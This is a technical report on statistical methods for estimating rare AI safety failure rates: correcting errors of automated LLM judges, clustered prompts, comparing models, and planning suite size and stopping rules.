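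*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compares its best-performing model with the others using exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction, and reports both discordant counts for each pair. Reporting the counts is good practice because it lets readers recompute the tests. However, picking the best model from the same results implicitly compares every pair, so the correction should count all the pairs. Some models answered only 955 of the 1,664 questions, and a paired comparison with one of them can use only the questions both models answered.

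*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes analysing all the models together, using analysis of variance or a mixed model that also accounts for clusters of questions. The paired test for two models is a special case of this approach, which the paper checks on simulated data and on six models that answered 1,497 questions. When failures are rare, a permutation test is a useful alternative because it doesn't rely on a normal approximation. The evaluator shuffles the models' labels within each template many times, keeping each model's results for the template together, and after each shuffle records the largest difference in failure rate between any two models. An observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of those largest differences. This test accounts for both the clustering and the number of comparisons, but it can't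 make up for having only a few templates with failures.

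## Correcting for errors of an automated judge

All the intervals so far assume that every label is correct. Often a language model labels the responses, because people can't read thousands of them after every update. This judge misses some failures and flags some harmless responses. When failures are rare, the false alarms matter more, because almost all the responses are harmless.

### How judge errors change the count

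Write θ for the true failure rate, s for the judge's sensitivity and f for its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. The judge flags a share s of the failures and a share f of the other responses, so the expected flagged rate is

q = θs + (1 − θ)f.

Model C's observed failure rate is zero. If its true rate is also zero, a judge with 98% specificity would still flag about 2% of its responses, or 10 of 500, the same number as model A's real failures. The ordinary Wilson interval for 10 in 500, 1.1% to 3.6%, would exclude the true rate of zero, and a larger suite would narrow the interval around the wrong value of about 2%.

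If a judge has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the flagged rate is too high when the true failure rate is below f/(f + 1 − s) and too low when it is above. With 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, this threshold is 16.7%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a weaker judge on 1,000 responses and found that uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except near the rate where false positives and missed failures cancel.

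### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ̂ = (q̂ − f̂)/(ŝ − f̂).

The denominator equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and harmless responses at the same rate. When J is 0, the flags carry no information and the correction divides by zero.

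The evaluator estimates s and f from a calibration set, which holds responses with both a human label and a judge label. Suppose the judge flags 19 of model A's 500 responses. In the calibration set it flagged 45 of 50 known failures and 4 of 200 known non-failures, so its estimated sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 98%. The corrected rate is

(3.8% − 2%)/(90% − 2%) = 2.05%,

close to the true count of 10 in 500. The 19 flags could be 9 of the 10 failures and 10 false alarms. Had the judge flagged fewer than 10 responses, the estimate would have been negative, and the evaluator would report it as zero.

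### An interval that includes calibration error

The corrected rate combines three estimated proportions, each with its own sampling error. The delta method approximates the formula by a straight line around the estimates and adds up the resulting variances. With m₁ known failures and m₀ known non-failures, and independent items throughout, the variance is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / J².

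| Source of uncertainty for model A | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Flags on the 500 test responses | 43.5% |
| Specificity, from 200 known non-failures | 56.0% |
| Sensitivity, from 50 known failures | 0.4% |

The standard error is 1.47 points, compared with 0.63 points if every label were correct, and the interval runs from −0.8% to 4.9%. Specificity contributes most to the standard error because nearly every response is a non-failure. Its variance is multiplied by (1 − θ)², which is 0.96, while the variance of sensitivity is multiplied by θ², which is 0.0004.

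Ten times as many known non-failures would lower the standard error to 1.04 points, but ten times as many known failures would leave it at 1.47. Even if the evaluator knew both error rates exactly, the standard error would be 0.97 points, because the number of false alarms varies from suite to suite.

Lee and colleagues propose labeling a small pilot set and then dividing the remaining budget between the two groups to make the interval as short as possible. For model A, their rule would assign about 229 of the 250 calibration items to non-failures, which would lower the standard error only to 1.42 points. It would also leave only 21 failures for estimating sensitivity, and sensitivity matters more when the judge finds no failures.

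### The adjusted interval

The delta-method interval has the weakness of the Wald interval. If the judge had flagged none of the 200 known non-failures, it would treat the specificity as exactly 100%. Lang and Reiczigel published an adjusted interval in 2014, and Lee and colleagues adopt it for language-model judges. It has four steps:

1. Add z²/2 flagged and z²/2 unflagged responses to the test results.
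2. Add one correct and one incorrect judge label to each calibration group.
3. Recompute the corrected rate and its standard error from the enlarged counts.
4. Shift the centre by 2z²[θs(1 − s)/m₁ − (1 − θ)f(1 − f)/m₀], add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and cut off the interval at 0 and 1.

For model A, the adjusted rate is 1.95%, the shift is −0.06 points and the interval is 0% to 5.1%.

Lee and colleagues count correct answers as positives, so their "sensitivity" is the share of good responses that the judge accepts. This report counts failures as positives, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. Evaluators get the same interval if they swap the two error rates and subtract the limits from 1. In the paper's simulations, the interval's coverage was close to 95% at all 21 accuracies from 0% to 100%, including those equivalent to failure rates of 0% and 5%. The test items and calibration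 items were independent.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead computes intervals for the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and converts the limits back, which keeps them between 0 and 1. For model A's Rogan-Gladen estimate, this would give 0.5% to 8.1%. The lower limit is misleading. Such an interval can never include zero, but the data don't rule zero out, since a judge that flags 4 of 200 harmless responses in calibration could plausibly flag 19 of another 500.

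### When the judge finds no failures

False alarms can only add flags, so the flagged rate q is at least θ times the sensitivity s, and θ is at most q/s. If the judge flags nothing, the evaluator can get an upper limit on θ by dividing an upper bound on q by a lower bound on s. Either bound may be wrong, so their error probabilities must add up to at most 5% for the limit to hold with 95% confidence.

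If the 5% error probability is split equally, zero flags on 500 responses give an upper bound of 0.74% on the flagged rate, and detecting 45 of 50 failures gives a lower bound of 78.2% on the judge's sensitivity. Together, these give an upper bound of 0.94% on the failure rate. The flagged rate is more uncertain in relative terms, so allotting it 4% and the sensitivity 1% lowers the bound to 0.85%. For correct labels, the rule of three and its exact form gave 0.60%.

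A judge with 98% specificity has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of flagging none of 500 harmless responses. For model C it would more likely flag about 10. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would then be zero with a standard error of 1.33 percentage points, which is too large to rule out a failure rate of 2%.

Reading those 10 responses solves most of the problem. If a person finds all 10 harmless, the suite has no confirmed failures. The probability of a confirmed failure is θs, so the same calculation applies and the bound is again 0.85%. For prompts from new templates, with model A's effective sample size of 151, the bound is 2.8% instead of the earlier 2.0%.

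This bound depends on the accuracy of the sensitivity estimate. Known failures often come from old attacks with blatant results that a judge easily recognizes. If any failures by model C are subtler, the judge may catch far fewer than 78% of them. The calculation also assumes that the human labels are correct.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen estimator models the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) only measures their average effect. People label a random sample of m responses from the test itself, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the flagged rate on the other n:

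θ̂ = q̂ − (1/m)Σ(judge label − human label).

If the sample is random, this correction is right on average whatever errors the judge makes, even if they depend on a response's topic or style.

Plain PPI gives the judge full weight even when its labels are noisy. The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human-labeled failure rate ȳ and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the flagged rates in the two parts:

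θ̂ = ȳ + λ(q̂ − q̂_cal).

At λ = 1 the estimator is plain PPI, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The variance is smallest when λ equals n/(n + m) times the covariance of the human and judge labels, divided by the variance of the judge labels. If people label half of model A's 500 responses, the best λ is only 0.24.

The table applies the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues to a true failure rate of 2%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and 500 independent responses. The fifth row uses a different sampling design.

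| Use of human labels | Human labels | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on a random half | 250 | 1.72 |
| Plain PPI | 250 | 1.52 |
| Human labels alone | 250 | 0.89 |
| PPI++ | 250 | 0.79 |
| All flagged responses and a random sample of the rest | 250 | 0.66 |
| Every response | 500 | 0.63 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction and plain prediction-powered inference (PPI) do worse than human labels alone, because the judge's false alarms are about as common as failures and it adds more noise than it removes. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a corrected judge beats human labels alone, assuming that the judge can label unlimited responses. For example, with a failure rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 90%, the judge's specificity has to exceed about 98.6%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs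 of model responses, met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

In the fifth row, the evaluator uses the judge to decide which responses people read. They check all of the roughly 19 flagged responses to remove false alarms, and a random 231 of the other 481 to estimate how many failures the judge missed. The evaluator scales up any failures in that sample by 481/231 and adds them to the confirmed ones. The normal approximation is poor for so few events. Even if the sample contains no missed failures, up to four could plausibly remain among the responses nobody read. Still, this is the best use of 250 labels when failures are rare and the judge is reasonably sensitive.

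### Which estimator is most efficient

Chen and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, optimally tuned PPI++ has the smallest possible variance. Joint maximum likelihood, which fits the failure rate and both judge error rates at once, achieves the same variance. Plain PPI has the next smallest variance, and Rogan-Gladen has the largest of the four unless the judge is perfect.

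They checked this ranking on simulated sets of 2,000 items, of which humans had labeled 1% to 10%, with judges whose sensitivity and specificity were between 60% and 80%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals, because dividing by a J of 0.2 multiplies every error by five.

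The methods ranked in the same order on real data. The test used human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, two judges and 10% of the votes for calibration. Nominal 90% intervals from PPI++ and maximum likelihood had close to 90% coverage and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Intervals from plain PPI were 35 to 44 points wide. Those from Rogan-Gladen always contained the true win rate, which is unsurprising because they were 76 to 96 points wide.

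The lowest simulated failure rate was 10%, so these results provide little evidence about coverage for rare failures. A random sample of 250 responses from model A would contain about five failures, and λ, the sensitivity and the standard error would all depend on those five.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

When human labels are scarce, maximum likelihood can settle on implausible judge error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit the values it may choose. They count failures as positives, as here, and maximize

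n₁₁ log(θs) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − s)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)f) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + k₁ log q + k₀ log(1 − q).

The first subscript of n is the human label and the second is the judge label, so n₁₀ counts failures that the judge missed. Among responses without a human label, k₁ counts those the judge flagged and k₀ counts those it didn't. The constraints keep s and f inside 75% credible intervals, computed from the human-labeled responses with uniform priors. For a judge with 4 false alarms in 200, the false-alarm rate is limited to between about 1.3% and 3.7%.

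On two data sets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe model responses, the constraints lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which reduces the typical error by less than 5%. A version that groups the responses by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest.

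Shen and colleagues show that if the constraints fix the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, the estimated failure rate is biased, and adding data doesn't remove the bias. An error in the false-alarm rate causes (1 − θ)/θ times as much bias as an equal error in the sensitivity, where θ is the true failure rate. This is 49 times as much when 2% of responses fail. Constraining the rates to intervals instead of fixed values reduces the problem, but the theory doesn't cover this case, and the main experiments compare squared errors rather than the coverage of confidence intervals. These limitations make the method less attractive for a safety bound than its accuracy suggests.

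### Calibration sets that differ from the test

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen, which Chen and colleagues rank last. The two papers make different assumptions about where the calibration items come from.

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in the calibration set and the test set, while the share of failures may differ. They argue that teams often build a calibration set in advance to study the judge's errors, then use it for tests with different failure rates. Under this assumption, the Rogan-Gladen estimator remains correct in large samples because it uses only the judge's error rates from the calibration set. PPI uses the judge's average error in that set, which also depends on how common failures are there.

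In model A's calibration set, 50 of the 250 items are failures, ten times the share in the test. The judge flagged 49 of the 250, so its average error was −0.4 percentage points, and plain PPI would estimate model A's failure rate at 4.2%. PPI++ with λ computed from the calibration set would instead give 10.6%, because it starts from the human-labeled rate of 20%.

Chen and colleagues assume that people label a random sample of the test responses. The failure rate and the judge's behaviour are then the same in the labelled and unlabelled responses, apart from sampling error. PPI and PPI++ need no further assumption about the judge, and the efficiency ranking applies. Chen and colleagues leave calibration sets that differ from the test data to future work.

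The assumption that a judge's error rates carry over from the calibration responses to model A's could easily be wrong. Suppose the judge's specificity is 98% on the calibration responses but 97% on model A's, perhaps because model A adds long warnings about the dangers it refuses to explain. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would then average 3.1% instead of 2%. Checking a random sample of model A's own responses would reveal the additional false alarms. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style can influence a judge, and suggest an extension that lets its error rates depend on such features.

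The choice of estimator should depend on how the labeled responses were sampled. If people labeled a random sample of the test responses, PPI++ is the better choice. If the calibration failures come from other models or older tests, only Rogan-Gladen is defensible, and the evaluator should say that its validity depends on an untested assumption.

In a design between the two, the evaluator deliberately samples some test responses more heavily but records each response's probability of selection. For example, the evaluator might read all flagged responses and a random sample of the rest. Chen and colleagues outline an extension that weights each human-labeled response by the inverse of its selection probability.

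### Judge errors that cluster

All these variance formulas treat judge errors as independent, but a judge can err on a whole template. Suppose template 6 asks for harmless crime stories and the judge flags model A's answers to all ten variants. These are the false alarms among the 19 flags. The other nine are real failures: four in each of templates 1 and 2 and one in template 4.

The calibration items can be clustered too. Suppose the 200 known non-failures come from 20 other templates, and all four false alarms are in one of them. Suppose also that the 50 known failures come from ten templates, and all five misses are in one. The counts haven't changed, but the clustered standard errors are much larger.

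| Quantity | Standard error, independent items | Standard error, clustered by template |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 0.86 points | 2.24 points |
| False-alarm rate | 0.99 points | 1.95 points |
| Sensitivity | 4.2 points | 9.5 points |
| Corrected failure rate | 1.47 points | 3.35 points |

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses a bootstrap that resamples test items and calibration items separately, so that the interval reflects both. For clustered data, the evaluator can resample whole templates instead, as in the cluster bootstrap for a single rate:

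1. Draw 50 test templates with replacement, keep all the judge's labels in each, and compute the flagged rate.
2. Draw 20 templates of known non-failures and ten of known failures in the same way, and compute the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity.
3. Put the three values into the Rogan-Gladen formula.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results.

For model A, the interval runs from 0% to about 9%, with negative values set to zero. More than a quarter of the resamples give an estimate of zero or less. False alarms occur in only one test template and one calibration template, so the interval is probably too narrow, for the same reason as in the single-rate bootstrap.

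If the calibration items come from the suite's own templates, each resample has to keep a template's test and calibration items together. Template 6 would then raise the flagged rate and the estimated false-alarm rate in the same resamples, so part of the error would cancel. Resampling the two sets separately would miss that cancellation.

If the claim is about these exact 500 prompts, the judge's mistake on template 6 is a fixed feature of the suite. Subtracting an average false-alarm rate measured on other templates then leaves a bias, which can be removed by reading the 19 flagged responses but not by rerunning the suite.

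### Repeated ratings and several judges

Asking the same judge again does little to reduce its errors, because most of them recur. In the study mentioned earlier, seven open models judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference, and ten ratings of one item were equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the least correlated judge in the main prompt condition, with ρ = 0.50, twenty ratings were equivalent to 1.89, already close to the limit of 1.99.

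Some methods estimate a judge's error rates from repeated ratings alone, without human labels. They can fail badly if they treat the ratings as independent. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data set in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, the nominal 95% intervals from a binomial model missed the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers. Under this model, ten identical verdicts imply a reliable judge, so it underestimated the total error rate every time. Intervals from a beta-binomial model contained the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers in 90% of cases on the part of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and in 57% on a harder part.

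Different judges make partly different mistakes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* split the variance of an average safety score on AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests, into components. Three judges used several versions of the judging instructions to rate 141 responses by four models to 36 prompts.

| Source of variance in the average score | Share |
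|---|---|
| Differences between judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the instructions | 12.4% |

Judges account for 73% of the variance, and adding items would not reduce the largest part. Disagreement was concentrated in the roughly 6% of cases that were borderline, while the rest were clearly safe. Going from one judge and one set of instructions to three of each is projected to cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Keeping three judges but using five sets of instructions and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

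These shares come from a small set of demonstration prompts and only three judges. They also measure agreement rather than correctness. If all three judges misclassified a crime story as criminal advice, they would contribute no variance, so a panel doesn't replace human labels.

### Judge errors in model comparisons

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the false alarms cancel on average and the difference between the flagged rates is

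q_B − q_A = J(θ_B − θ_A).

With J = 0.88, the true difference of 2.4 points between models A and B shrinks to 2.1 points in the flagged rates. The direction is right, and two equally safe models still get equal flagged rates on average. A paired test on the flags is therefore still a valid test of whether the models differ, although it is less likely to detect a difference.

Unequal specificity is much more harmful. Suppose two models both fail on 2% of prompts, but the judge's specificity is 98% for one and 96% for the other. The judge would flag 3.8% of the first model's responses and 5.7% of the second's. With 5,000 independent prompts per model, this spurious gap would be about 4.6 standard errors. Unequal specificity can also hide a real difference. If the specificity were 96% for model A and 98% for model B, their flagged rates would be 5.7% and 5.9%, although B fails more than twice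 as often.

Evaluators often calibrate a judge on one model and reuse the result for others, which saves human labels. When the Rogan-Gladen estimate for one model is then subtracted from that for another, the false-alarm rate cancels, leaving (q̂_B − q̂_A)/Ĵ. This removes the largest source of calibration uncertainty and gives a reassuringly narrow interval. PPI++ does not provide an alternative, because Fiedler shows that it must reduce to the same estimator to remain unbiased with shared calibration.

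Sharing is only justified if the judge treats both models alike. If the calibration comes from another model, the bias in the estimated failure rate is

[θ·Δs − (1 − θ)·Δc]/J,

where Δs and Δc are the judge's sensitivity and specificity for the tested model minus those for the calibration model, and J belongs to the calibration model. At a 2% failure rate and J = 0.88, a specificity 2 points lower adds 2.2 points to the estimate, more than doubling it. A sensitivity 10 points higher adds only 0.2 points.

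Fiedler tested shared calibration on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed their reasoning with the final answer removed. The calibration labels came from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

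| Subject and judge | True difference | Shared calibration | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −8.9 | −15.6 to −3.0 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −5.7 | −10.6 to −1.0 |

In biology, Gemma 3 had a small true advantage over Qwen, but the corrected estimates showed a large and apparently certain disadvantage. The uncorrected differences, −12.7 and −11.5 points for the two judges, also had the wrong sign but were closer to the true difference. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large as judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen.

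Calibrating separately for each model avoided the false certainty, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with labels for both models estimated the difference at about +14 points, which was in the right direction but too large.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with intervals. These figures would have given a clear warning in biology. But in mathematics the intervals for the difference in J included zero, even though shared calibration produced a significant difference between two nearly equal models.

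These judges were far weaker than one with J = 0.88, partly because they couldn't see the final answers, so a good safety evaluation would have less bias from dividing by a small J. But equal values of J are even less reassuring when failures are rare. If the judge's sensitivity is 2 points higher for one model and its specificity is 2 points lower, J is the same for both models, but the bias is 2.3 points. Safety evaluators should therefore compare the specificities directly. Detecting a difference between specificities of 98% and 96% with 80% probability takes roughly 1,100 labeled non-failures per model.

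Checking the flags takes less work. The judge would flag about 19 of model A's responses and 29 of model B's. People can read these 48 responses without knowing which model wrote them and remove the false alarms from both counts, so differences in specificity no longer matter. The judge may still miss more of one model's failures than the other's, but at these rates that has a smaller effect. If its sensitivity were 90% for A and 80% for B, the expected difference in confirmed failures would be 1.7 points instead of 2.4.

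## Planning a suite and reporting its result

Once model A's suite has run, the evaluator can do little to narrow an interval of 0.7% to 5.7%. While planning the suite, the evaluator could use the same working time to add templates, add variants of each template or collect more human labels, and some of these narrow the interval far more than others.

### Templates or variants

Suppose each new template costs c₁ and each variant costs c₂. In a safety suite, c₁ is mostly the time an expert needs to devise and check an attack. c₂ covers filling in the template, running the model and labeling the response. With k templates of m variants, the total cost is k(c₁ + mc₂) and the variance of the failure rate is

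p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/(km).

The cost is proportional to k and the variance to 1/k, so their product doesn't depend on k. The best m minimizes this product, which, leaving out p(1 − p), is

(c₁ + mc₂)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = c₁ρ + c₂(1 − ρ) + c₂ρm + c₁(1 − ρ)/m.

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

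Survey statisticians use this formula to decide how many households to interview in each village. In *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, Pettersson and Sisouphanthong credit it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work.

If a template takes an hour and a variant takes three minutes, the ratio is 20. With model A's ρ of 0.26, the best number of variants per template is √(20 × 0.74/0.26) = 7.5. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) tabulates the formula and, at this ratio, gives 8 for a ρ of 0.25 and 7 for 0.30.

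At these rates, model A's suite took 75 hours. The table shows other suites that could have been built in the same time, for a failure rate of 2%.

| Variants per template | Templates | Standard error if ρ = 0.26, points | Standard error if ρ = 0.84, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 68 | 1.35 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 62 | 1.19 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 53 | 1.14 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.14 | 1.83 |
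| 20 | 37 | 1.25 | 2.12 |
| 50 | 21 | 1.60 | 2.81 |

Ten variants per template was a good choice for model A, but for model B, with a ρ of 0.84, the formula gives an optimum of two. Since nobody knows ρ exactly before the test, a compromise is safer. With four variants, the standard error is within 5% of the lowest value in both columns, and the design effect depends much less on the estimate of ρ. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong also treat the optimum as a rough guide, because costs and ρ are uncertain and one survey measures many things with different correlations. The Laos survey they describe used 15 households per village for practical reasons, although eight or nine would have been optimal for many urban estimates. At a ρ of 0.05, this reduced efficiency by only 2% to 6%.

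Even when variants cost very little, using many more of them lowers the standard error only slightly. If a program fills in the templates and a judge labels the responses, the cost ratio might be 2,000, and the formula gives about 75 variants per template. But as m grows, the variance approaches ρp(1 − p)/k instead of zero. With 50 templates and a ρ of 0.26, the standard error is 1.14 points with ten variants per template, 1.03 with 75, and never below 1.01. Doubling the number of templates, with ten variants each, would lower it to 0.81. Extra variants help even less when they are more alike. With a ρ of 0.74 and 20 templates, Qiu calculates that going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

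The estimate of ρ can come from earlier results on the same suite, which require no new model calls, or from a pilot. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. Qiu's pilot on mathematics problems used 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation, so such a pilot is worth running only if many evaluations use its estimate.

### Repeated runs and human labels

If the claim covers only the prompts in the suite, evaluators must decide how many prompts to run twice within their budget. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs. Their design runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. The second runs hardly affect the estimated score, but they show how often two runs of the same task disagree. If disagreements are rare, the interval for the score over all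 4,400 planned runs can be narrower. Cheng and colleagues compared this design with uniform random sampling on recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Of the 16 model configurations they tried, all but one had a narrower average interval under the new design, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

The gain may not carry over to rare failures. With 500 prompts, 125 of them run twice, the paper's simplest interval would be ±1.7 points even if every pair of runs agreed. That is wider than the ordinary Wald interval for a 2% failure rate, which is ±1.2 points. The paper's main experiment uses a different interval.

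Time spent labelling responses by hand is time not spent writing templates. Suppose that running and judging a variant takes almost no time, a person needs three minutes to read a response, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Reading all responses from 50 templates takes the full 75 hours and gives a standard error of 1.14 points. If people read every flagged response but only a random quarter of the others, the time saved is enough for 15 more templates, and the standard error falls to 1.05 points. Reading only a tenth of the unflagged responses leaves time for 70 templates in total, but the standard error rises to 1.09 points because each missed failure the readers find then counts ten times. These figures are for planning, and the evaluator still has to allow for the readers often finding no missed failures, since the judge would miss only one or two in the whole suite.

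A pilot can also show whether to spend money on more judges rather than more items. In the AILuminate example, where judges caused most of the variance, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* projects that using fewer items and more judges would cut the standard error by 9% at the same cost.

### How large the suite should be

To estimate a rate near p to within ±h, a suite needs about

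n = D × 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h²

prompts, where D is the design effect. For a 2% rate and a margin of 1 point, this is 753 independent prompts. With model A's design effect of 3.3, it is about 2,500 prompts from 250 templates, or 375 hours of work at the prices above. The formula uses the Wald interval, which is adequate for planning. The Wilson interval would run from about 1.2% to 3.3%.

For rare failures, setting the margin as a share of the rate is often more natural. Estimating the rate to within half its value takes about 15 effective failures, and estimating it to within a quarter takes about 60. If the true failure rate is half as high, the suite therefore has to be twice as large to give the same relative precision.

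A suite with the right expected width can still be too small to support a decision. If the true rate is 2% and the developer has to show that it is below 3%, the upper limit must fall below 3% in most repetitions, not just on average. An 80% chance of this takes about 2,050 effective prompts:

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p(1 − p))]²/(p₀ − p)²,

with p = 2% and p₀ = 3%. (If the developer expects no failures at all, the rule of three gives the minimum size.)

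For a comparison of two models on the same prompts, Miller gives the number of independent questions needed to detect a difference δ. With one attempt per prompt, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the formula becomes

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²,

where d is the share of prompts on which only one model fails. Clustering multiplies this by the design effect of the difference, which was 4.4 for models A and B.

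| Goal | Independent prompts | Prompts in templates of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 2% rate to within 1 point | 750 | 2,500 |
| Estimate a 2% rate to within 0.5 points | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Show that a 2% rate is below 3% | 2,050 | 6,800 |
| Tell 2% from 4.4%, if d = 3.2% | 430 | 1,900 |
| Tell 2% from 3%, if d = 3% | 2,350 | 10,300 |

The existing suite of 50 templates can reliably detect only differences of about 4.7 points or more. Miller suggests new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example where 969 are enough to detect a difference of 3 points. A 3-point difference is modest for two models that score around 50%, but very large when one model fails 2% of the time and the other 5%.

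A suite also needs enough templates with failures to give a usable estimate of ρ from its own results. Model A failed in 8% of templates, so a suite would need about 125 templates to have ten with failures on average.

### Stopping early

Testers often stop at the first failure, since one is enough to start repairs. The observed rate is then badly biased. With independent prompts and a true rate of 2%, one failure divided by the number of attempts averages 8%, because early failures give very high values. The tester can either finish the planned suite or use an interval made for this stopping rule. If the first failure comes on prompt N, the limits are

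1 − 0.975^(1/N) and 1 − 0.025^(1/(N − 1)).

For a first failure on prompt 100, the interval runs from 0.03% to 3.7%.

Stopping when the result looks good biases the result in the other direction. Suppose a developer wants to show a failure rate below 1%, recomputes the one-sided 95% bound after every prompt, and stops as soon as the bound falls below 1%. That can happen after 299 prompts with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two, and so on. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass within 1,000 prompts about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

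Patching the model and starting again has a similar effect. If ten successive versions all had a failure rate of 0.6%, each would have a 5% chance of passing 500 new independent prompts, and there would be a 40% chance that at least one version passed. Reusing the same prompts is worse, because the patches target the failures those prompts revealed. The final test needs templates that were not used in the repairs, and the report should mention the earlier runs.

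Developers who want to check results as they arrive can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate at once with 95% probability, however often anyone looks. Cheng and colleagues cite several constructions. A simple one for independent attempts keeps every candidate rate p for which

(n + 1) × P(X = x) > 0.05,

where P(X = x) is the binomial probability of the observed count. It works because 1/[(n + 1)P(X = x)] compares how likely the results are on average over all possible rates with how likely they are at p. If p is the true rate, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. For 10 failures on 500 prompts, the interval is 0.5% to 5.3%, compared with 0.96% to 3.65% for Clopper-Pearson.

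Planning a few looks at the results widens the interval less than allowing unlimited looks, and it also works for clustered items if each look comes after a complete batch of templates. With five looks, the evaluator allots a fifth of the 5% error probability to each, so each interval is computed at the 99% level. Model A's Wilson interval for new templates would then widen from 0.7%–5.7% to 0.5%–7.5%.

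Earlier results can also determine which prompt to run next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each prompt's success probability separately and next runs the prompt expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. The paper points out that a Bayesian posterior stays valid when prompts are chosen this way, while intervals like Miller's assume a sample size fixed in advance. To estimate how many prompts exceed a chosen success rate, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on two agent benchmarks. It had little advantage on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them. A model would probably behave just as uniformly on a safety suite with rare failures. The method treats prompts as independent and doesn't cover prompts outside the benchmark.

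### Dropping items and choosing categories

After a test, people tend to examine the failures more closely than the passes. Suppose a fifth of the 500 prompts are ambiguous, including a fifth of the 10 that model A failed. A reviewer who checks only the failures will drop 2 prompts and report 8 failures on 498, or 1.6%. A reviewer who checks every prompt will drop 100 and report 8 failures on 400, which is still 2%. The remedy is to write the exclusion rules before the test, apply them to all prompts without seeing the outcomes, and report the result with and without the excluded prompts.

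Choosing which categories to report causes a similar bias. Suppose the suite had ten harm categories with 50 independent prompts each, and the true failure rate was 2% in all of them. Each category would have a 36% chance of showing no failures, so at least one would almost certainly show none. The usual one-sided bound for 50 prompts with no failures is 5.8%, but it holds only for a category chosen in advance. If all ten categories had a true rate of 5.8%, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one showed no failures.

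With the Bonferroni correction for ten categories, the bound becomes

1 − 0.005^(1/50) = 10.1%.

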